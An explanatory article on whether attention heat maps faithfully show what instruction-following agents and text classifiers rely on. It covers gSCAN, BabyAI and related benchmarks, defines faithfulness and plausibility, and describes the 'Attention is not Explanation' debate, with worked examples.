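# Attention maps in instruction-following agents: whether they are faithful and how this is checked

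## How instruction-following agents work and how attention maps are drawn from them

An instruction-following agent is a computer system that takes a sentence and an observation of its surroundings and outputs actions meant to do what the sentence says. The surroundings may be a grid of coloured shapes, a simulated house or a real table with a robot arm above it. Researchers usually build the agent as a neural network. They train it to reproduce correct action sequences from demonstrations, or they use reinforcement learning, which gives it a numerical reward for reaching the goal. Nobody writes the rule that the trained network uses to turn words into actions, so success alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned what the words refer to.

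Many of these networks have an attention component, which gives each word or each part of the scene a weight every time the agent acts. Shading the scene by these weights produces a heat map, which researchers often present as showing what the agent attends to. Judging that interpretation requires knowing what the weights do inside the network.

### One command, from sentence to action

In one example, an agent on a six-by-six grid is given the command "walk to the small yellow circle". The agent stands in row 2, column 1, facing east. A yellow circle of size 2 lies in row 4, column 4, a yellow circle of size 4 lies in row 1, column 5, and a red square lies in row 6, column 2. One correct answer is to walk three times, turn right and walk twice. The size-2 circle is the "small" one only because the other yellow circle is larger. If the other circle were size 1, the size-2 circle would be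 the big one.

The example follows the rules of gSCAN, a test environment for agents that act on commands. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN together with a fairly standard network, which is the agent used here. The network receives each grid cell as 16 numbers, not as a picture. Four of the numbers mark the colour, three the shape, four the size, and five the agent's position and heading.

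A recurrent network first encodes the command. It processes the six words one at a time, in both directions, while keeping a memory of the words already processed, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) per word. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the grid, produces one vector per cell. Some filters are seven cells wide, so a cell's vector includes information about cells up to three steps away.

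A second recurrent network, the decoder, then outputs the actions one by one. Before each action, it computes a weight for every word and averages the word vectors with those weights. It uses this average and its memory to compute a weight for each of the 36 cells, then averages the cell vectors in the same way. From the two averages, its memory and the previous action, it calculates a probability for each of six actions (walk, push, pull, stay, turn left, turn right) and outputs the most likely one. The network receives the grid only once, in its starting state, so even at the last step the map over cells shows the grid as it was at the beginning.

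### The weights

Both sets of weights come from the same formula. For each element i, a word or a cell, the network calculates a score eᵢ from the element's vector and the decoder's current state. The softmax function turns the n scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The network then passes on the weighted average

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where hᵢ is the vector of element i. The weights α are the attention weights. They are never negative and they always sum to one.

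Suppose the scene had only three elements, the small yellow circle, the large yellow circle and the red square, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every vector were a single number, say 1 for the small circle, 2 for the large one and 5 for the square, the weighted average would be 0.67 + 0.49 + 0.45, or about 1.6.

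The square has little more than a third of the large circle's weight but adds almost as much to the result, because its number is larger. A heat map shows the weights but not the vectors. The weights are also relative, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. They sum to one at every step, and some cell will nearly always be the brightest, even when no part of the scene matters to the next action.

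### Kinds of map

An attention map is a drawing of attention weights, and the gSCAN agent produces two maps at every step. One shades the six words of the command, and the other shades the 36 cells. Neither map shows which word led to which cell, because the decoder averages the words together before it scores the cells.

That requires word maps, one map over the scene for each word of the instruction. In the running example, the map for "yellow" would ideally be bright on both yellow circles, and the map for "circle" would be bright on circles of any colour. It is less clear what the map for "small" should look like, because which circle the word refers to depends on which circles are being compared. To produce word maps, an agent has to compute weights over the scene once per word, which the gSCAN network does not do.

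A saliency map can look like an attention map, but it shows how strongly the agent's output depends on each part of the input. Researchers compute it from gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes slightly, or by altering part of the input and recording what happens to the output. Attention weights are intermediate values in the agent's computation, and their definition does not guarantee that they agree with a saliency map of the same step.

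Other heat maps over a grid belong to neither kind. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2019) built a navigation agent that estimates, for each cell of a floor map, the probability that a person following the directions would be there. A separate movement module then heads for the predicted goal. They present this design as easier to explain, and they have some reason to, because the map shows the estimate that the movement module acts on. A bright cell in an attention map is not a prediction of where the agent will go.

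### Three gridworlds and what their simulators store

A gridworld is a simulated environment divided into discrete cells. The experimenter knows exactly what each cell contains, so heat maps are easy to compare with the cells' contents.

In gSCAN the simulator stores the contents of every cell, the correct action sequence and the one object that the command refers to. The generator ensures that this target is unique, and whenever a command contains "small" or "big" it adds a distractor of another size so that the agent cannot ignore the word. The benchmark mainly tests held-out combinations, which are pairings of familiar words or attributes that never appear in training. The running example, a command to walk to the small yellow circle, tests one of these. During training, circles of size 2 appear as targets under descriptions such as "the circle" or "the big circle", but never as "the small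 circle". Ruis and colleagues found that their network produced the whole action sequence correctly in about 98% of ordinary test cases, but in only about 35% of cases where a circle of size 2 was called small. When the command also named the colour, the figure was 53%, roughly what picking at random between the two circles of that colour would give, so an agent of this sort may well be guessing in the running example.

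*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a gridworld with 19 levels of increasing difficulty and with doors, keys, boxes and balls to find and move. A fixed grammar can generate about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". Other researchers call this templated language, but its designers distinguish it from templates because the grammar defines a meaning for every sentence it can produce. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven window of cells in front of it. The simulator has access to the whole grid and the structure of the instruction, and a program called the verifier checks whether the agent's actions achieved the goal.

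Two features of BabyAI complicate any comparison between a map and the "right" object. "Go to a red door" is satisfied by any red door, so more than one object can be right. An instruction may also require objects that it never mentions. To open a locked green door, for example, the agent must first find a green key. A map that highlighted the key would miss the door named in the instruction but might still accurately show what the agent used. BabyAI's simplest level puts a single object in an empty room. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent can solve this level without understanding any language, so success there doesn't show that the agent understood the instruction.

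Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a manual instead of a command. In their environment, MESSENGER, the agent moves on a ten by ten grid and must fetch a message and bring it to a goal while avoiding enemies. The manual describes which entity plays which role, and the roles change from game to game. Crowdworkers wrote the 5,316 descriptions, so an aeroplane may be called a "jet", a "flying machine" or an "airliner". Some descriptions match nothing on the grid. Others concern two entities of the same type, which the agent can tell apart only by whether they approach, flee or stand still.

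The simulator stores the true pairing of descriptions and entities, but the agent can't see it and has to learn it from rewards alone. This link between words and the things they refer to is the agent's grounding. The agent that Hanjie and colleagues designed computes attention weights over the manual for each entity on the grid. This gives a map over the text for every entity, the reverse of a word map. They chose a gridworld partly because its discrete entities make it possible to check the learned pairings explicitly.

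All these simulators store the task ground truth, which is the object or description that the text refers to. They don't record the model ground truth, which is what the trained network's computation depended on. A heat map is meant to show what the network depended on, but the simulator can only be used to check whether the map matches what the text refers to.

### How papers present the maps

The gSCAN paper uses its attention maps as evidence of what the agent knows. In one test the target lay to the south-west of the agent, a direction that never occurred in training, and the network got no sequence right. It typically walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. Because the attention weights were high on the target's cell, Ruis and colleagues concluded that the agent knew where to go but not how to get there. The agent's behaviour also gave some support for this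 conclusion, since it ended in the correct row or column 63% of the time.

*FollowNet* (Shah, Fiser and colleagues, 2018) contains a clear example of an attention map over words. The paper describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to follow directions such as "go out the door and turn left" through simulated houses. The agent's attention weights over the words depend on what it currently sees. The heat map covers a single episode, with the words down one side and the time steps along the other. The weight on "left" rises at steps 5 and 6, just as the agent turns left, and towards the end the weight moves to "the hallway".

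We would expect this if the word caused the turn, but we might also see it if the word did not. In this network, visual information reaches the choice of action both directly and through the attention weights, so the sight of an opening on the left could raise the weight on "left" and separately favour a left turn. Shah and colleagues also report that the agent completed 52% of new instructions, against 40% for the same network without attention. This is good evidence that the attention layer improves navigation, but it does not show whether the layer's weights explain a particular turn.

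A single example episode may have been chosen selectively. *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation* (Suhr and Artzi, 2018) is unusually open about this and describes its example as hand-picked. Its agent follows series of instructions, such as ones for pouring coloured chemicals between seven beakers. For each action, the agent computes six sets of attention weights: one over the current instruction, one over the earlier instructions, and two each over the starting state and the present state. In the example, the instruction is "It turns completely brown". The weights over earlier instructions fall mostly on "brown one", the phrase that "it" refers to, and the weights over the beakers fall on the one that the agent is changing.

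They then drew examples at random and found that the weights do not always match intuitions about where they should lie. They print one random example from each of their three domains, and the agent chose the right actions in all three, so a mismatch there cannot be explained by the agent failing. It could mean that the map misrepresents the computation, or that the map is accurate and the agent solves the task in a way a person would not expect, and inspecting the map cannot show which.

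Later agents produce many more maps to choose from. In *Do Visual Imaginations Improve Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents?*, Perincherry, Krantz and Lee (2025) gave navigation agents generated pictures, called imaginations, of the landmarks named in an instruction. To see how one agent used them, they examined its transformer, a network whose several layers each have many parallel sets of attention weights, or heads. They focused on the heads that most strongly linked the generated picture to the matching words, then looked at which views of the building the picture was linked to. A generated unicycle was linked to views of the real unicycle, not to views of a nearby bicycle.

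The selection guaranteed that the pictures matched the words, as the researchers acknowledge, so only the match between picture and building could fail. They add that the patterns do not directly imply a causal relation between the attention scores and the agent's decisions. This caution seems justified, because the pictures had a modest effect. The agent succeeded in 67.3% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings with the correct pictures and in 66.2% with pictures taken from other instructions.

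The older practice has nonetheless continued. *SG-WAM* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that predicts both a short video of the near future and the movements to carry out, guided by a second model that relates the instruction to the scene. The paper presents heat maps of the attention from actions to video as evidence that this guidance makes the robot follow its instructions. The attention weights in its model concentrate on the object named in the instruction, while those in a comparison model, which encodes the instruction separately from the scene, spread over several objects and the robot's arm.

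He and colleagues take this as an indication that the guidance directs the model to the relevant region, but they report no test of the maps themselves. Their better evidence, which does not depend on the heat maps, is that removing the guidance lowered the success rate on a set of simulated table-top tasks from 98.7% to 97.2%.

In each of these cases, a person judges whether the bright areas fit the sentence. This can establish that a map is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the agent's computation relied on. Suppose the gSCAN agent walks to the small yellow circle, and the map is brightest on that circle's cell. The agent may have taken the position from that cell, or from a dimmer cell nearby whose vector carries some of the same information. The map would look the same either way, so finding out whether it is wrong requires other evidence.

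## What it means for a map to be faithful

Someone who concludes from a heat map that an agent "attends to" the red ball could mean three things. The first is that the ball's cell has a high attention weight. The second is that the agent's action depends on the ball, so removing or moving it would change what the agent does. The third is that the words "red ball" refer to that object in the agent's learned vocabulary. The map shows only the attention weight, and each of the three can be true without the other two.

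### Weight, dependence and reference

Suppose the instruction is "go to the red ball", and a grey box in the corner gets 80% of the attention weight. If the box's vector is all zeros, it adds nothing to the weighted average, and the agent may well choose the same action if the box is removed. The map would then give most of its weight to an object that the action doesn't depend on and the instruction doesn't mention.

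If a wall stands between the agent and the ball, and the agent turns left because the wall blocks its way, the action depends on the wall even though the instruction doesn't mention it. The wall's cell may also have almost no attention weight, because a neighbouring cell's vector or the agent's memory can carry the same information.

An agent's behavior shows what a phrase refers to only over many episodes. Suppose an agent reliably picks red balls over blue balls and red boxes, so that "red ball" means to it what it means to a person. If the ball is at the far end of a long corridor, the agent would first step forward whether the ball was red, blue or missing. The attention weight at that step could lie anywhere, and "red ball" would still refer to the ball.

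An agent can also learn a different meaning for a word than its trainers intended, and correct behaviour in training won't reveal the difference. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* with an agent that receives a single word and must bump into one of two objects in a simulated room. During training, the nonsense word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent met neither black things nor pencils in any other context, so "dax" could have meant either "black" or "pencil". In the test, the agent had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the fork, as if "dax" meant black, while one that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words leaned towards the pencil.

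Researchers don't always distinguish the three senses in their wording. *Which way is 'right'?* (2023) reports that navigation models that rank candidate paths are "almost only attending to noun tokens", but it bases this on a measure of how much each type of word influences the prediction. The finding is therefore about what the prediction depends on, which an attention map could neither establish nor refute.

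### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. Much of the later literature uses these definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, such as one that a judge trusts as the reason a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

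They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither people's opinions of the explanation nor correct answers supplied by people. Someone who could tell that a map was faithful just by looking at it would already understand the network and wouldn't need the map. An explanation also has to cover the system's mistakes, and the correct answer doesn't show how the system made them.

They also do not accept usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system whose heat map highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. This map would help people make better decisions, because they would trust the output only when the map looked sensible, but they would learn nothing from it about how the system works.

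Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) first describe a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision. To make this more precise, they imagine an oracle that sorts the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant ones as a human reader would, and they count attention as faithful if most of its weight falls on the relevant words. This test measures plausibility. If a network relied on a quirk of its training data that a human reader would judge irrelevant, an attention map that correctly showed this would fail the test.

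The same paper notes that in a recurrent network, the vector for a word carries information from the whole sentence, so the weight belongs to the word in its context. The cell vectors in the gSCAN network also carry information from beyond their own cells, so a map can correctly show which vector the network used and still mislead about which cell's contents mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the system it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who searches for an input where it misdescribes the system will eventually find one. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular systems and tasks, and for particular inputs. An agent's maps might be reliable for colour words and poor for size words, and a user who knew this could still find them useful.

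A graded measure of faithfulness can be simple. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, studied a network that judges how one party in a sentence feels about another. They masked one word at a time to find the word whose loss lowered the network's confidence most. Then they counted how many words a person would have to check, starting from the highest attention weight, before reaching that word. They measured plausibility separately, in part by asking crowdworkers which maps made sense. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the network relied on, although the network performed reasonably well.

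A map can also be wrong in two ways, and it helps to know which. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes them in language models that list the pieces of information they relied on. Omission is leaving out a piece that influenced the answer, and false attribution is listing a piece that did not. On a heat map, an omission is a dark cell that the action depended on, and a false attribution is a bright cell that made no difference, such as the one that appears even when nothing in the scene matters to the next action.

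### Task ground truth and model ground truth

To find either error, a researcher needs to know what the computation depended on (the model ground truth), but a gridworld simulator stores only what the instruction refers to (the task ground truth).

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same line. Some features are responsible for the correct label because of how the data arose. Others influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. They test explanations against the features that influence the model, and they find those by intervention. If f(x) is the model's output for input x, the importance of a component S is

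g = f(x) − f(x without S)

For an agent, f could be the probability of the action it takes. If the agent turns left with probability 0.9 in the full scene and 0.3 with the ball removed, the ball's importance for that turn is 0.6.

Comparing an attention map with the target's location takes no account of the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects to such comparisons for this reason, because the true explanation depends on the model as well as the input. If two agents solved a scene in different ways, their maps would still be scored against the same location. The objection also applies to gridworlds, even though their contents are known. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features that experimenters had built into synthetic data.

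The two ground truths can differ widely. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a network on a multiple-choice reading test, where it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and answer options, the network gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally got right. A person needs the question to choose an answer, so a human annotator would mark its words as essential, but a faithful map of this network would often give them little weight.

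One difficulty with intervention is that the result depends on what the researcher changes. Ju and colleagues compared three methods of scoring words by importance, and could make any of them come out best by choosing whether the test deleted words, replaced them with likely substitutes or overwrote them with padding. They conclude that such tests measure how closely one scoring method agrees with another.

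Gridworlds reduce the problem but don't remove it. A scene without the ball is still an ordinary scene, while a sentence without one of its words may be nonsense. In the earlier example, the small yellow circle has size 2 and the larger one has size 4. If the researcher deletes the larger circle, an agent that understands "small" still walks to the circle of size 2, so the larger one appears not to matter. But if the researcher shrinks the larger circle to size 1, the same agent should walk to that one instead.

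The example also shows a general limit of heat maps. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that treating a heat map as an explanation means assuming that the parts of the input contribute independently. Relative words break this assumption, since one number per cell cannot express that the agent chose one circle because another is larger.

### Four cases for "go to the red ball"

Suppose an agent is told to "go to the red ball" in a room with a red ball and a blue ball, and its attention map is bright on one of them. To test whether the agent's action depends on the map, a researcher overwrites the attention weights so that they fall on the other ball, and leaves everything else in the network unchanged.

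| | Forcing the map onto the other ball redirects the agent | Forcing the map changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the red ball | Plausible and faithful | Plausible but unfaithful |
| Map on the blue ball | Implausible but faithful | Implausible and unfaithful |

If the map highlights the blue ball and that attention leads the agent to walk there, the agent has made a mistake and the map shows where. A test that rewarded maps for marking the red ball would penalise this map even though it is accurate. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes more generally that a model can be wrong while the explanation of it is correct, and that explanations are especially useful when a model relies on something no person would use.

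If the map highlights the red ball and forcing it elsewhere doesn't change what the agent does, the agent is using some other path through the network to find its way. The map may still mark the object the agent used, even if the attention layer played no part. In that case it is at best an indicator that happens to agree with the computation, and someone would have to establish separately how often it agrees for each kind of scene.

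Showing that an agent's actions depend on its map does not settle what the map's bright cells mean. In a room with only two balls, an agent told to go to the red one could succeed by marking the blue one and avoiding it. Forcing the map onto the red ball would then send the agent to the blue one. The map correctly shows which ball the agent used, but anyone who took the bright cell for the destination would be wrong.

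Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, built a similar four-way classification for systems that answer questions about pictures. They run the system on all the objects in a picture, on only the relevant objects and on only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. Well-grounded and poorly grounded answers can each be right or wrong, which gives four classes, including wrong answers that are well grounded.

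They also checked how well attention tracked this classification in one system. The ranking of objects by attention weight matched the relevant objects at a rate of 60.9% for well-grounded answers and 26.6% for answers that failed the grounding test. Attention evidently carried some information about what the system relied on, but a good match on a single picture proves little, because attention sometimes matched the relevant objects even when the answer failed the test.

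### The argument from matching maps

Researchers often infer more from a matching map than this allows. The argument usually runs as follows.

1. The map is brightest on the thing that the instruction refers to.
2. The agent succeeds.
3. Therefore the map shows what the agent used.

*Improving Cross-Modal Alignment in Vision Language Navigation via Syntactic Information* (2021) gives a typical example, with an attention map over the words of an instruction that begins "Walk past the shelves and out of the garage". The paper's agent uses the sentence's grammar, and its attention weight moves from "the shelves" to "the garage" as it proceeds. The comparison agent's weight stays on the same few phrases. The paper infers that its agent has learned a better alignment between instruction and scene and uses it to choose actions.

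Both premises are about the task, but the conclusion is about the network. Success at the task is weaker evidence about the network than one might expect, because an agent can often reach the right place without seeing the objects that the instruction names. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested six agents that follow instructions through photographed buildings, after masking every object in the pictures that the instruction mentioned. The agents still succeeded in more than 44% of episodes on one set of instructions and more than 32% on another. Their performance fell by between 5% and 24% relative to normal, which was only two to five percentage points more than when the researchers masked the same number of objects at random.

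The argument has some merit. Most of these agents are not directly trained where to attend, and training adjusts the attention weights only through their effect on the output. If the weights fall on the target in thousands of randomly arranged scenes, they probably helped the agent at some stage of training. This doesn't show that the finished agent needs them, because the network may since have learned to work without them. It also doesn't show that they mattered at any particular step.

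The argument lacks a premise connecting the map to the action, namely that the agent would have acted differently if the map had marked something else. Moving the ball can't establish this, since the map and the agent might both follow it only because both respond to the same cell vectors. A more direct test is to change the attention weights while keeping the scene the same. If the network is simple enough, a researcher can also work out from its weights what it computes. Another option is to build the agent so that information about the scene can reach the action only through attention.

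Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, come close to the last of these. Their gSCAN agent has a small network for each word, and these networks communicate only through attention maps. They say that one can inspect the maps to see what the words refer to, and that if the agent picks up the wrong object because a word attends to the wrong place, the maps will show this. The design supports their claim much better than a map that merely looks right would. But information outside the maps can still affect what the agent does, since each word's network also receives the scene and keeps its own memory. Jacovi and Goldberg would say the claim still needs testing. They say the same of attention in general, which many researchers took to be interpretable by design until experiments with altered attention weights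 cast doubt on it.

### Why agents are harder than classifiers

Most of this thinking comes from work on classifiers, which take one input and give one output, but an agent acts many times. Hill and colleagues' agent typically needed about 60 actions to reach an object. The network has its own state at each action, so a map that is faithful at one step may have no effect on the action at the next.

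Memory makes this worse, because an agent can choose a route at the first step and then follow it from memory for the next ten. Forcing the map during those ten steps would change nothing, and a researcher who tested only those steps would call the maps unfaithful, although the first map may have determined the whole route. In BabyAI, the agent sees only the cells in front of it, so the ball may be out of view by then. The agent would then be relying on an object that has no cell in the current map.

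For questions about a map, the agent's next action is a better measure than its success at the end, because an agent that takes a wrong turn can sometimes correct it. Its success rate may hardly change even when the intervention changed its action. Zhu and colleagues mirrored some of the views from left to right. Success fell by 30% for an agent that can backtrack, and by 36% to 59% for the other five. The researchers suggest that backtracking let that agent recover from wrong turns.

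Finally, agents need information that the instruction doesn't mention. Hill and colleagues attribute part of their agent's slow start in learning words to having to learn skills that have little to do with language, such as telling objects from walls. When Zhu and colleagues masked all visible objects, not just those mentioned in the instruction, the agents lost between 30% and 67% of their success. The comparison is rough because masking all objects damages far more of each picture, but it suggests the agents get a good deal of information from things the instruction leaves out.

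Commands in gSCAN don't give the agent's position, so an agent that reliably walks to the right cell must have taken its position from the grid. A faithful map might well give high weight to the agent's own cell, but a score that compares the map with the goal cell would count that weight as an error. Maps for individual words have a further problem. The command has no word for a wall, so the agent's reliance on one must either be missing from the maps or appear in the map of an unrelated word.

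It is less clear which objects are irrelevant when an agent follows instructions than when a system answers questions. Reich and colleagues can delete everything that a question doesn't concern and expect a well-grounded system to give the same answer. But deleting a wall that an instruction doesn't concern may open a shorter path, and then even an agent that understood the instruction perfectly would change its action.

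## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began in 2019 with text classifiers, which assign passages of text to categories. Instruction-following agents compute attention weights with the same formula, but some of the arguments depend on other ways in which agents and classifiers differ.

The classifiers resemble the language half of the gSCAN agent. An encoder produces one vector per word, called a hidden state, and the final layer receives only the attention-weighted average of these vectors. Since the words can affect the output only through this average, these networks should be a favourable case for using attention weights as explanations.

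### Agreement with other measures, and alternative weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected that if attention weights faithfully explain an output, they would agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights would produce a different output. They tested both expectations on ten English datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes, questions about short texts and pairs of sentences.

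"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one based on leave-one-out importance, which is how far the output changes when a word is deleted. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings match, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 for one class of newsgroup posts to 0.47 for one class of discharge notes. Between attention and leave-one-out importance, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

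Attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients when the model used a simple feedforward encoder, which processes each word on its own. The average τ was between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is weaker with a recurrent encoder because it can mix information from the whole text into every hidden state.

They acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the ground truth about how much each word matters to a network. A long text also contains many irrelevant words, whose order in any ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those two generally agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

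In one test of whether different attention weights change the output, researchers randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed and recorded the median change in output. The change was often small, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. In one negative film review, the attention map highlighted the word "waste", and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

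They then searched for weights α̃ as different as possible from the original weights α that would leave the output ŷ almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tests whether a model's attention weights can change greatly while its output stays almost the same. For each text, a search looks for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones without changing the output by more than a small limit, ε. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they put weight on no words in common. Total variation distance measures the change in output as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of output probabilities. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For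 many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. The two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction, so Jain and Wallace consider a heat map that highlights either one misleading.

Discharge notes of diabetic patients were an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the output for these notes, probably because a few words in each note are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

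### Identical hidden states

A small example shows how two very different maps can produce the same output. Suppose a text has three words with hidden states h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (1, 0) and h₃ = (0, 1). Two sets of weights give:

0.7h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 0.2h₃ = (0.8, 0.2)

0.1h₁ + 0.7h₂ + 0.2h₃ = (0.8, 0.2)

The final layer receives the same two numbers however the 0.8 is split between the first two words, so the weights can't show which of those words mattered.

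A defender of attention could correctly reply that the network used only one of these sets of weights to average its hidden states, and that the difference has consequences. If a researcher sets the first weight to zero and rescales the other two to sum to one, the average becomes (0.33, 0.67) in the first case and (0.78, 0.22) in the second. But a heat map is drawn over words, not hidden states. In a recurrent encoder, the second word's state may be (1, 0) only because the encoder copied that information from the first word. The output would then depend on the first word under both sets of weights, including the one that puts 0.7 on the second.

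Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary recurrent classifiers come close to this situation. Because the weights sum to one, the score of a text is the weighted average of the scores that its hidden states would each get alone:

W(α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ) + b = α₁(Wh₁ + b) + … + αₙ(Whₙ + b)

In a plot of these separate scores for one film review, most words, including neutral ones, scored nearly the same as the whole review. Averaging nearly equal numbers gives nearly the same result whatever the weights, which would explain why shuffling the weights changes the output so little.

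They then retrained the classifier with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. Its F1 score on film reviews, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, barely changed, from 84.2 to 83.5 out of 100. But shuffling the attention weights now lowered the score by 18 points, compared with 5 before. The attention formula was the same in both networks, so the original classifier's insensitivity to shuffling came largely from the encoder. In a preliminary test without the penalty, adding layers to the encoder made the classifier even less sensitive, and with three layers shuffling lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

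### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states by importance. They ignored what the encoder had done to the words beforehand. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten categories. To test a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the classifier chose a different category.

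Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports attention as an explanation. But the effect was often tiny. In networks that attend over whole sentences, the predicted category changed in only about 8% to 12% of texts when the top sentence was removed but not when a random one was. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed it, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the category.

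They therefore also removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted category changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks that attend over hundreds of words, they often had to remove a large share of the words before the category changed, so even a correct ranking would have been too long to serve as an explanation.

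The encoder mattered here too. Category changes came much sooner when a convolutional encoder combined each word with only its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. This conclusion is milder than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper and fits both sets of results better.

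### The reply: test whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the altered weights. One objection is that a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network was trained to work with that component. The network might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand, so they aren't rival explanations of its behavior.

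They also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second valid explanation doesn't make the first one false. The average film review in the data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number. A search that can set every word's weight separately for each review will almost certainly find another combination that gives the same result.

Jain and Wallace had anticipated some of this. They accepted that the inserted weights might be unlikely and that an output can have several explanations, but they thought a network should highlight all the explanations when there are several.

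Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, but on the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They argue that where equal weights do as well as learned ones, the model doesn't need attention, so attention doesn't explain its output and altering the learned weights has little effect.

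Another test was to train the same network eight times from different random starting points. On notes of patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a great deal between runs. Finding very different weights for those notes through a search is therefore less surprising than it seems. This is hard to count as a defence of attention, though, because someone relying on the maps would get a different explanation from each run.

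The main proposal was to train an entire adversarial network, whose outputs match the original's on every text while its attention weights differ as much as possible:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary, b is the original, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the maps apart. Training did produce such networks, including one that had an F1 score of 0.906 on film reviews, against 0.902 for the original, with an average JSD of 0.405 between their weights. Searching one text at a time had made the weights look even easier to change, but the trained adversaries still support much of the original claim. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this test gives strong evidence either way. An adversary that has to copy the original's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns in the data, and so end up with similar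 weights.

The last test measured how well a simple network did the task when it was given the attention weights and scored each word without its context.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
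| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

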